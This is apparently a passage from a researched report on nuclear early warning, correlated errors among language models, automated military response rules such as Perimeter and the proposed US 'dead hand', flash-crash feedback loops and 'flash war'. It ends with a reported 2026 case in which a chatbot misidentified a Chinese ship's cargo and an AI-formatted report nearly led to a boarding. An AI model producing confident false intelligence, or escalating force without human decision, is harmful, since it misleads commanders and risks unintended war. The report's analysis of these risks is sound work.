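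False ship tracks are much more likely to distort strategic warning than tactical warning, because early-warning systems use their own infrared satellites and radars to detect missiles. Neither NATO nor Russia is known to have changed its alert level because of the false tracks that Global Fishing Watch found. But one of them, in June 2021, showed the British destroyer HMS Defender sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while the ship was actually docked in Odessa. A few days later the destroyer sailed through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said that its forces fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. A false track that day showing the destroyer closer to shore would have been much harder to dismiss.

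### Satellites that serve conventional and nuclear missions

Equipment can also link rivals when one country uses it for two purposes. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles and also alert the defences that shoot down conventional ones. An enemy fighting a conventional war therefore has a reason to attack the satellites, which would damage the nuclear warning system too.

James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has developed this argument in most detail. He and his colleagues call such overlaps between nuclear and conventional forces "entanglement". In *For Better or for Worse* (Acton, 2019), he gives four reasons why the danger is growing. Conventional and cyber weapons can now reach command systems that once only nuclear weapons could threaten. More of the equipment has both nuclear and conventional uses.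 The United States has cut back on spares to save money. All three major nuclear powers have war plans that include attacks on an enemy's command systems.

An attacker would have few satellites to target. According to an older count in War on the Rocks, the United States would rely on six satellites to detect a nuclear attack and four to communicate with its nuclear forces once it had retired its earlier systems. Ground stations and aircraft provide some backup.

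*Reducing the Risks from Nuclear Entanglement* (Acton, Li and Zhao, 2018) describes a scenario in which China is losing a conventional war and attacks American early-warning satellites so that its regional missiles can get past American defences. Washington might think that China was trying to disable the defences that protect the American homeland against a small nuclear attack. Acton calls this "misinterpreted warning", because the United States would mistake a conventional operation for preparation to use nuclear weapons.

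The attack could cause escalation even if Washington understood China's motive. The United States plans to limit the damage from a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons before they can be launched, and finding mobile missiles would require much of the same equipment. American leaders might fear that if they waited, they would lose this option before the war turned nuclear. *Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) calls this the damage-limitation window. Acton later added a preface because some readers might conclude that such an operation could succeed. He thinks it would almost certainly fail against Russia or China, but leaders who don't fully understand that might still be reluctant to give up the option.

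In either case, the United States might respond by attacking China's anti-satellite weapons, perhaps with strikes deeper inside China than before, or by threatening to use nuclear weapons. China might then disperse its mobile nuclear missiles to protect them, which American intelligence could interpret as preparation for a launch.

The argument also applies to Russia's early-warning radars, which track objects in space and so could help Russia attack American satellites. The United States might destroy the radars to protect its satellites, and Russia could mistake this for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Acton and colleagues think that if the United States attacked Russia's warning satellites instead, Russia might begin preparing its silo missiles for launch, so that it could fire them quickly if its radars then failed or detected an attack.

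A country that relies on launch on warning has more to fear from losing its sensors. Acton therefore expects the risk to rise if China adopts the posture, because an attack on its new warning satellites might convince Beijing that it had to use its missiles or lose them. If the United States deployed conventional long-range gliding missiles, it would have a new reason to attack Russian and Chinese warning satellites, because ground radars mostly cannot detect these missiles but infrared satellites can detect their launch.

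Cyber operations add more ways to misread an attack. In an article for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Acton warns that a victim might mistake spying for sabotage, that malicious software could spread by accident from conventional systems to nuclear ones, and that a country might blame its opponent for a third party's work. According to a Russian analysis published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), nuclear command systems are too isolated to be easily hacked, but the radio channels that control warning satellites are more vulnerable. Interfering with those channels might create a false warning of attack.

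The United States has tried to deter attacks on these systems with public warnings. In its 2018 nuclear policy review, it said it might retaliate with nuclear weapons. In 2020 an American official, Christopher Ford, warned of a "significant and potentially drastic escalation", according to The Diplomat's *Space-Based Nuclear Command and Control and the ‘Non-Nuclear Strategic Attack’* (2020). Acton considers the nuclear threat disproportionate and thinks an adversary might dismiss it as bluster.

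No war between major nuclear powers has tested any of this, so the argument that entanglement is dangerous rests on war plans, equipment and incentives. Leaders already fighting a conventional war could reasonably see the loss of a satellite as part of that war. Acton and colleagues acknowledge that few people in China or Russia consider inadvertent escalation a serious risk, but argue that this makes escalation more likely, because leaders who dismiss the risk do less to prevent it and assume the worst when something ambiguous happens. The strongest reason to worry is that an attack on the infrared satellites would remove the means of checking what the attack meant, because officers could no longer apply the two-source rule. If Blair's account of NORAD's crisis practice is right, they might also have counted the lost satellites as evidence of an attack.

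### AI models that make the same mistakes

Language models are AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and write reports. An officer who consults models from two different companies might treat their answers as independent opinions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether such answers are independent.

The researchers collected hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. They left out correct answers because two good models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

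| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But more accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their companies and designs differed. On Helm, sharing a company raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while making either model one standard deviation more accurate raised it by about 5. Although better models make fewer mistakes, a second good model may be less useful for catching the ones that remain.

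Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both missed. Kim and colleagues found no publicly stated connection between the two. A buyer who wanted independent advice could not have known from the companies' names that the models' errors were so similar.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions, and there were 160 that every model got wrong. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, about 23 per cent of them would have chosen the most common one. But on one question all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did.

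Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because multiple-choice questions often include one especially tempting wrong answer that many human candidates also pick. Models may also agree on a "wrong" answer because it is right and the answer key is mistaken. The leaderboard results show that different models are far from independent, but not how much of the similarity comes from common training.

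In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) used a task closer to intelligence work. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus. Spiro subtracted the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't) from each forecast and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect match. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some random variation.

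That figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Every model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome, so the errors can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. If half the events happened, two forecasters who independently picked random numbers between 40 and 60 per cent would have errors correlated at about 0.99. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, but the comparison is fair only if both figures were calculated the same way.

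Spiro also found that all three models tended to overestimate the chance that an event would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. If rival commands used models with a similar bias to estimate the chance of an attack, both could be too alarmed at the same time. The models date from 2024, so the size of the bias is out of date. Spiro found no sign that the models' biases had spread to the people forecasting on Metaculus, but the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated.

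There is good evidence that Chinese military researchers have used American models. After studying Chinese military publications, patents and purchasing records, Recorded Future (2025) judged that Chinese military intelligence work very likely uses models from Meta, OpenAI and BigScience, an international research project. Meta and BigScience have released models that anyone can download and run on their own computers, so a foreign military can use them without the developer knowing. In *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Baptista (2026) reported that a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents found researchers had also used answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train Chinese ones. A model trained on another model's answers could plausibly pick up some of that model's mistakes.

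China is also turning to its own suppliers. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found procurement documents showing that the Chinese military is adopting models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. About a dozen military tenders named DeepSeek in 2025, according to Taiwan News, and analysts see this as a push for "algorithmic sovereignty". Using DeepSeek makes China less dependent on American companies, but the leaderboard results suggest that models from different suppliers can still make the same mistakes.

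Applying these findings to nuclear commands is an inference. Researchers have measured shared errors on exam questions and public forecasts, and have documented military research and purchases. There is no public evidence that two rival commands use related models to assess each other's nuclear forces, or that such models would make the same mistake in a crisis. Each side would probably add its own secret data and ask questions in its own language, which might make the errors less alike. The 60 per cent figure also cannot be used directly in the earlier calculation about correlated alarms, because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often the second is wrong when the first is.

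### When common information helps

Rivals who see the same evidence can also agree more easily on what happened. Global Fishing Watch exposed the false warship tracks with free European satellite images that anyone, including Russia, could check. A live webcam in Odessa showed HMS Defender at the dock while its false track led to Sevastopol. When the destroyer later sailed past Crimea, it broadcast its real position, probably to show that its passage was lawful.

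Governments can take this common evidence away. In 2026 the US government asked satellite companies to restrict images of the Middle East because it feared Iran was using them to choose targets, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026). Planet Labs told its customers that it was complying, while Vantor said its restrictions followed company policy. Earlier in the war, journalists had used such images to show that damage to American bases was worse than the government had admitted. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors soon offered images of the same places. Iran could therefore still buy images, while journalists and aid groups found it harder to check either side's claims.

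Rivals with entirely separate sources are less likely to make the same mistake, such as trusting the same false image, but they also have less evidence that both will accept. Shared information is most useful when it is independent of the disputed signal and both sides can examine the original data.

Data that could correct a false report also has to arrive in time. The European radar satellite that exposed many of the false tracks images a given place in Europe about every other day. That may be soon enough to correct a false report of a fleet leaving port, but it is far too slow to check whether a missile warning is real.

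## Automated responses and escalation at machine speed

A false warning does little harm until someone acts on it. In June 1980, a duty officer at Strategic Air Command acted on one under instructions to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. An automated response rule gives a machine the same kind of instruction. These rules vary in how much of the decision they automate.

| What the rule decides | Example | Can people reverse it? |
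|---|---|---|
| Raising an alert | Software passes an alarm straight to the high command | Yes |
| Moving forces | Software orders mobile missiles to leave their garages | Yes, but the rival may already have reacted |
| Firing in self-defence | A warship shoots at anything that looks like an incoming missile | No |
| Retaliating | A computer orders a nuclear strike after detecting an attack | No |

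Weapons that can fire automatically in self-defence are already common. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that air and missile defences have had automatic modes since at least the 1980s. A warship's crew can switch to this mode when missiles may arrive too fast for people to respond. Crews have seldom used it in war, so there is little experience to learn from. Keeping a person in charge does not always prevent mistakes. American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In both cases the operators had the final say and trusted a wrong signal from their radar, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019).

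Automated rules for less drastic actions, such as raising an alert, may link rivals more closely than rules for nuclear retaliation. Designers can let weak evidence trigger an alert because officers can cancel it, but the rival may see the alert and respond before it is cancelled. A rule for nuclear retaliation would be far more destructive, but it would not contribute to a spiral of alerts if only nuclear explosions on its own country's soil could trigger it. The best-known Soviet system worked roughly this way.

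### Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand"

Soviet planners feared that an American strike on Moscow would kill the country's leaders before they could order retaliation. The Perimeter system, which entered service in the mid-1980s, was meant to make retaliation possible even then. Its rockets carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and could send launch commands to missile silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

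Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, reconstructs the procedure from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories:

1. In peacetime, the equipment is physically unable to carry out a launch order.
2. If a serious alarm reaches the General Staff, the duty officer sets up a conference call, which probably has to include the political leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agree, they send a "preliminary command". This makes it possible to transmit a launch order but does not launch anything.
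3. The General Staff then waits for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders who are still alive decide what to do, and they may choose not to respond.
4. The preliminary command also authorises a reserve command post to order a launch, but only if it confirms nuclear explosions and establishes that both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post are gone.
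5. If those conditions hold, the reserve post can fire the command rockets, which tell the surviving missiles to launch.

Accounts disagree about whether a person makes the final decision. The journalist Nicholas Thompson, who interviewed former Soviet officials, told KPBS (2009) that the power to launch passes to "some junior official in a bunker". Horowitz and colleagues collected similar accounts, in which the system detects explosions by their light, radiation, ground shock and pressure. It then waits between 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt, and if none comes, it gives launch authority to the bunker's duty officers.

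General Varfolomei Korobushin had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems. In a 1992 interview published in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), he said that a system called Dead Hand would launch all the remaining missiles automatically, with "no need for anyone to push a button". Asked whether an earthquake could set it off, he said the system was off and would be activated only in a crisis.

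In a 1985 document, Oleg Belyakov, a senior Soviet Communist Party official in charge of military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. He wanted leaders to switch it on in a crisis and tell the enemy they had done so. Russian Nuclear Forces Project's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) concludes that the Soviet Union never built this system, and that people often confuse it with Perimeter.

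Podvig's reading is probably right for 1985, since Belyakov is unlikely to have complained about the neglect of a system already in service. That could have changed by the time Korobushin spoke seven years later. But his interview was recorded in notes rather than on tape, and other former officials said that a dead hand was studied or even developed but never put into operation. How much freedom the people in the reserve post had and Perimeter's exact condition today are still unknown, although a former commander of Russia's missile forces has said that Perimeter works and has been improved.

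The conditions in step 4 make Perimeter much harder to set off by mistake than launch on warning. Sunlight on clouds or a faulty chip would not be enough, because sensors on the ground would detect no explosion. But the conditions are not fully independent, because one accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could satisfy both by tripping the sensors and destroying the command post. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have treated a single explosion as an accident and held their fire. An officer in the bunker could make the same judgment, but an automatic system would hold fire only if its programmers had allowed for that case.

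### The American proposal of 2019

In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (August 2019), the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin proposed letting a machine decide much more, arguing that new weapons were leaving presidents too little time to respond. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might arrive six minutes after launch, less than half the time they estimated for a submarine-launched missile. Stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning and destroy the command system before it could respond.

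They considered three other remedies. The United States could put its missiles on roads and railways so that enough would survive a first strike, but it would have to accept many American deaths before responding. It could strike first on strategic warning, which they called contrary to American values. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals to push them towards arms control, which would fail if one of them refused to negotiate.

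Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand, and direct the strike. They stressed that this went far beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose its response "based on its own assessment of the inbound threat". They also acknowledged that AI fails often and that a machine can't learn nuclear war by playing it millions of times, as it can with the board game Go. They wrote that their main concern was to get Washington to face the problem, whichever option it chose.

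The replies were mostly hostile. O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, disputed that warning time had shrunk. Russia's Avangard glider is harder to track than an ordinary long-range missile, but it is slower over long distances, which gives leaders more time. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Submarines had been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien also argued that an enemy would feed the system false data before a war and attack its sensors once fighting began, so it would lack the reliable information that a Go program has about the board. He suggested cheaper remedies, such as mobile command posts and restoring in-flight refueling to the president's aircraft.

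Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, strongly supported military AI, but *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2019) quotes him as saying "there is one area where I pause", meaning nuclear command. In *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (Lowther, 2019), a co-author of the proposal explained that they had chosen a provocative title to attract readers.

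O'Brien is more convincing on gliders than on cruise missiles, which he agrees are hard to detect. But automation would not solve that problem either. A computer cannot respond to a stealthy missile that the sensors miss, and if they report one that isn't there, a faster response leaves less time to discover the mistake. In the earlier worked example of a crisis, a single alarm meant only a 9 per cent chance of a real attack, so a machine that fired on one alarm would be wrong about ten times in eleven. Perimeter does not act until it detects explosions, whereas the American system would have acted on warning, so every weakness of the sensors would have affected it.

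Breaking Defense (2025) reported that by January 2025, nobody on either side of the American debate wanted AI to decide on a launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that people must make this decision. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that every nuclear state would keep to it, because automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz and colleagues expect automation to appeal to any country that doubts its forces could survive a first strike. They report that Chinese officials worry more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm, which would make a fast automatic response more attractive. This worry is a reason to automate detection, but it doesn't show that Beijing wants a machine to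 order a launch.

### Two booksellers' pricing programs

Rival militaries don't test their automated systems against each other, so the clearest examples of independent rules interacting come from commerce. In April 2011 a researcher in the lab of Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, a book about how fruit flies develop. Used copies started at about $35, but two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, were offering new ones for $1.7 million and $2.2 million. Eisen tracked the prices and explained the cause on his blog.

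Each seller evidently used a program to set its price as a multiple of the other's. Once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, slightly undercutting it. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not have the book. If a customer trusted bordeebook's better ratings enough to pay extra, bordeebook could buy profnath's copy and keep the difference.

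Each rule makes sense if the other seller's price stays put. Together, they multiply both prices every day by:

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

The prices therefore rose by about 27 per cent a day and doubled roughly every three days.

| Date in 2011 | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | $1.73 million | $2.20 million |
| 9 April | $2.19 million | $2.79 million |
| 18 April | $18.65 million | $23.70 million |
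| 19 April | $106.23 | $134.97 |

Over ten rounds, bordeebook's price rose from its 8 April level to a peak of $23,698,655.93, almost exactly the increase produced by multiplying by 1.2684 ten times. On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's price soon fell to 1.270589 times that amount. If both programs had kept running, bordeebook's price would have been back above $23 million in about seven weeks.

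As with two countries' alerts, the outcome depended on whether the two reactions multiplied to more than 1. The seller profnath alone could have stopped the climb by setting its price below 0.787 times bordeebook's. A maximum price in either program would also have stopped it. Speed did not cause the failure, since a person had weeks to step in, but apparently nobody was looking. The mistake cost nothing because nobody bought the book.

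### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The year before, a much faster loop had hit the American stock market. A joint inquiry by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published in September 2010, reported that share prices were already down more than 4 per cent that day because of worries about European debt. They then fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly.

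The inquiry traced the fall to the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the prices of 500 large American companies. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. Its program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number traded across the market in the previous minute, whatever the price.

| Time in New York | Event |
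|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 | High-speed trading programs, which have bought about 3,300 contracts, begin selling too |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed programs trade over 27,000 contracts, for a net purchase of only about 200, and the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange in Chicago automatically stops E-Mini trading for five seconds |
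| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to rise |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund's program treated heavy trading as a sign of many willing buyers. But the high-speed programs were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without adding buyers. The higher volume made the fund's program sell faster, which gave the high-speed programs more contracts to resell. For a sale of this size within the previous year, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

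The halt worked because the Chicago exchange controlled all trading in the E-Mini. Its computers were set to pause trading when the next trades would have moved the price too far. Buy orders had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers returned. The fund's program kept selling under the same rule until about 2:51, but it did far less harm once there were enough buyers, and prices rose.

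There was a second crisis in individual shares. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically after the sudden price changes, and some firms withdrew from the market altogether. With few genuine offers left, orders were filled at placeholder prices that nobody had expected to use, and some shares changed hands for a cent or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier values. Regulators also introduced circuit breakers that halt trading in an individual share when its price moves too fast. The existing market-wide breaker had not tripped because the market fell by less than the 10 per cent threshold.

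The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* uses the crash to warn military commanders but simplifies it. The paper compresses a fall of over 9 per cent into five minutes and calls high-speed trading the main cause. The inquiry's account began with the fund's sale and described how high-speed programs made the effects worse. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with entering large false orders that day to mislead other traders' programs. He later pleaded guilty, though economists still dispute how much his orders contributed to the crash. The military equivalent would be an enemy who learned a system's rules and fed it signals that triggered them.

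### From flash crash to flash war

In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre warned that machines reacting to each other could cause a "flash war", a conflict that spirals out of control before people can intervene. Chinese military writers have speculated about a related "battlefield singularity", a point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions.

The argument is that a side whose weapons react faster has an advantage, so its rival feels pressure to automate too, even if it doubts the machines' judgment. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, asking what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made bad decisions but made them faster. As in Raushenbakh's example, neither side can test the two systems together beforehand. A minor clash could then set off a series of attacks that neither government wanted, with no equivalent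 of a stock exchange operator to halt them. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no practical way to impose a speed limit on war.

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law says that requiring human approval might delay escalation without preventing it. A commander who is told that Russian tanks are crossing a border may have only minutes to respond. That is too little time to check the warning, so the commander may approve whatever the system proposes. A system designed to win the battle may also recommend escalation because it isn't designed to account for the wider war.

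In some ways war is a worse setting for such a loop than a stock market. No authority can halt both sides at once, so circuit breakers for military AI would need an agreement between enemies. The sinking of a ship also can't be reversed the way an exchange can cancel trades. Falling prices attract bargain hunters, who help a market recover, but casualties usually make governments less willing to stop fighting.

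Other differences make a flash war less likely. Weapons take time to reach their targets, whereas trades are almost instant. In the 13 minutes between the start of the fund's sale and the halt, a warship at 30 knots would cover about 12 kilometres. Bombers take hours to reach another continent, and dispersing mobile missiles also takes time. Most steps before the first shots therefore leave leaders time to make a telephone call, though this helps only if they use it.

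States can also choose not to respond. One side can help end a spiral of alerts by doing nothing, as the American air force did during Able Archer in 1983. This differs from the 2010 market crash, which trading firms made worse by withdrawing when the market needed buyers.

These objections are weakest where opposing forces are already close together. Two ships within missile range may have only seconds to react, and cyber operations need no travel time. An automatic exchange of fire at sea is therefore easier to imagine than an automatic nuclear war, at least while leaders keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. But a clash at sea could kill sailors and raise alert levels on both sides before either government understood what had happened.

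Even fictional flash wars take some time to unfold. In a scenario in Johnson (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, a collision between a Taiwanese patrol boat and an unmanned Chinese vessel leads to a limited nuclear exchange within 48 hours. Each side's AI interprets the other's precautions as hostile, and Taiwan's system automatically deploys coastal missiles. In a faster-moving story from NDU Press (2018), Chinese leaders approve a strike at 5:20 a.m. because they think an American attack is about to begin. Seven seconds later, an American system warns that missiles will land in the Philippines in 73 seconds, and by 6:24 a nuclear exchange is over. Neither story is evidence that such a war is likely, but in both the danger comes as much from people accepting the machines' interpretation of events as from the machines' speed.

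Discussing the Cuban missile crisis, Scharre says a commander can tell people to defend themselves without starting a war, and they will work out roughly what that means. He is not sure an AI system would understand the consequences in the same way, although his interviewer pointed out that recent language models can take context and stakes into account. A fixed rule cannot adapt like this, and somebody has to write it before knowing what the crisis will be.

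### How automation could buy time

Automation could also slow a crisis down. Thompson told KPBS that Perimeter was built to restrain the Soviet leaders. If radar showed an attack, they might have had ten minutes to choose between launching and losing the chance to retaliate. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait to see whether the attack was real, because the missiles could still be launched even if the leaders were killed. That would also explain why they kept the system secret. The United States would have had to know about it for it to work as a deterrent, but not for it to reassure the Soviet leaders.

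The argument is logical, but no public record shows a Soviet leader delaying a decision because of Perimeter. The wider Soviet posture gives it some support. According to Podvig, the Soviet Union expected to retaliate after absorbing a first strike, and one military document estimated that only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers would survive. These could still destroy 80 targets in the United States, so the leaders had less reason to launch quickly. Korobushin, however, told Hines and colleagues that the main aim had been to launch as soon as the Soviet Union detected an attack, and that an order could reach every launch site in 13 seconds.

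In Korobushin's account, satellites detected a launch about 30 minutes before impact, but the Soviet Union did not treat an attack as confirmed until radar had tracked the missiles, about 14 minutes before impact. Because the launch order took only 13 seconds to send, leaders could spend more than 10 of those 14 minutes deciding. Horowitz and colleagues argue that modern automation could also give leaders more time to decide, by sorting sensor data faster and carrying orders through damaged networks. But they warn that removing steps from the launch process leaves fewer chances to catch a mistake.

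Much of the benefit of automated retaliation comes from knowing that the ability to retaliate would survive an attack, and a country can have that assurance without letting a machine decide. Missile submarines provide it, as did the American command aircraft that stayed in the air around the clock for much of the Cold War. Automating communications protects a leader's ability to decide later. The 2019 American proposal would have undermined that ability by fixing the response before the crisis began.

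## AI-made assessments and the people who decide

Even a president with sole authority to launch depends on reports that other people write, increasingly with the help of AI. If such a report is wrong, commanders may raise an alert or send ships and aircraft towards a rival, even if no machine has authority over a weapon. In spring 2026, one such report brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship.

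### Where AI stands in late 2026

As far as outsiders can tell, the US military uses AI much more in conventional operations than in nuclear ones. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. It was still doing some nuclear work, such as using AI to protect nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) from cyberattack, but was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In 2025, Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3.

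Shanahan also thought it almost certain that AI would influence nuclear decisions indirectly. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors and intelligence networks feed or could feed into them. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines images, sensor data and intelligence to find targets. A guest on a 2026 Carnegie Endowment podcast said that every US combatant command has it. That would include Strategic Command, though it wouldn't show that Strategic Command uses Maven for nuclear work.

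Militaries may next use AI for early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to help the US Space Force reject false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for AI that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources to identify threats.

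The pressure to adopt AI comes from the Pentagon's leadership. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to make the military "AI-first". The armed forces reportedly used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, in operations in Venezuela and Iran. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

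Outsiders know less about China and very little about Russia. The documents behind Recorded Future's findings on Chinese military intelligence may not reflect official policy, and such material can be easy to misread. In January 2024 the South China Morning Post reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models, and shares in Baidu, one of the companies named, fell 11.5 per cent in a day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the journal paper behind the story described no military AI and no experiment with Baidu's model. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says only that Russia, like the United States and China, is experimenting with AI that advises commanders.

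All three countries keep the most important details secret. Outsiders don't know which models, if any, handle warning data, how often those models are wrong, or whether officers can see the evidence behind a model's conclusion.

### The Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

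According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

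The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like ordinary intelligence. NORAD had a similar problem in June 1980, when its test messages used the same format as real attack warnings. The ship report may also have seemed well supported because it drew on a manifest, open sources and intercepted signals. But a single chatbot had interpreted all of them, so their apparent agreement was much weaker evidence than agreement between separate analysts would have been.

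American forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, discovered that an AI chatbot had generated it and misidentified the cargo, and called the operation off.

CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) show that fewer than four of them support the most dramatic details.

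| Detail | Anonymous sources CNN cites |
|---|---|
| The US military made plans to intercept the ship | 4 |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | 2 |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | 2 |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | 1 |

CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial or government chatbot, although a former senior official said the two are not necessarily very different. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific headquarters responded to CNN's requests for comment.

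Keating (2026) observes in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that CNN's account does not explain exactly how officials found the error. If a rule required them to check the evidence before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though very late, but if one officer happened to be suspicious, the United States was lucky. CNN also reported that American military and intelligence organisations have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so another false report might not receive the same scrutiny.

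"Almost started a war" is one person's judgement. China might have responded to a boarding only with a protest, and there is no public evidence that either country changed its nuclear alert level. But a boarding would have passed the chatbot's error from the American command to the Chinese one. Chinese officers would have seen armed Americans seizing a Chinese ship, apparently on purpose, and had no reason to suspect a chatbot's mistake.

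Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad officers had always failed to question where their data came from. But with AI, she said, "it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment" and harder to see the sources behind it.

### How people treat a machine's advice

Keating calls the ship episode a textbook case of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output over other evidence. That is plausible, though nobody has said publicly whether the analyst doubted or checked the chatbot's answer. Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission).

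Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how far people rely on AI in a military task. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile by their shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and parts of the picture hidden.

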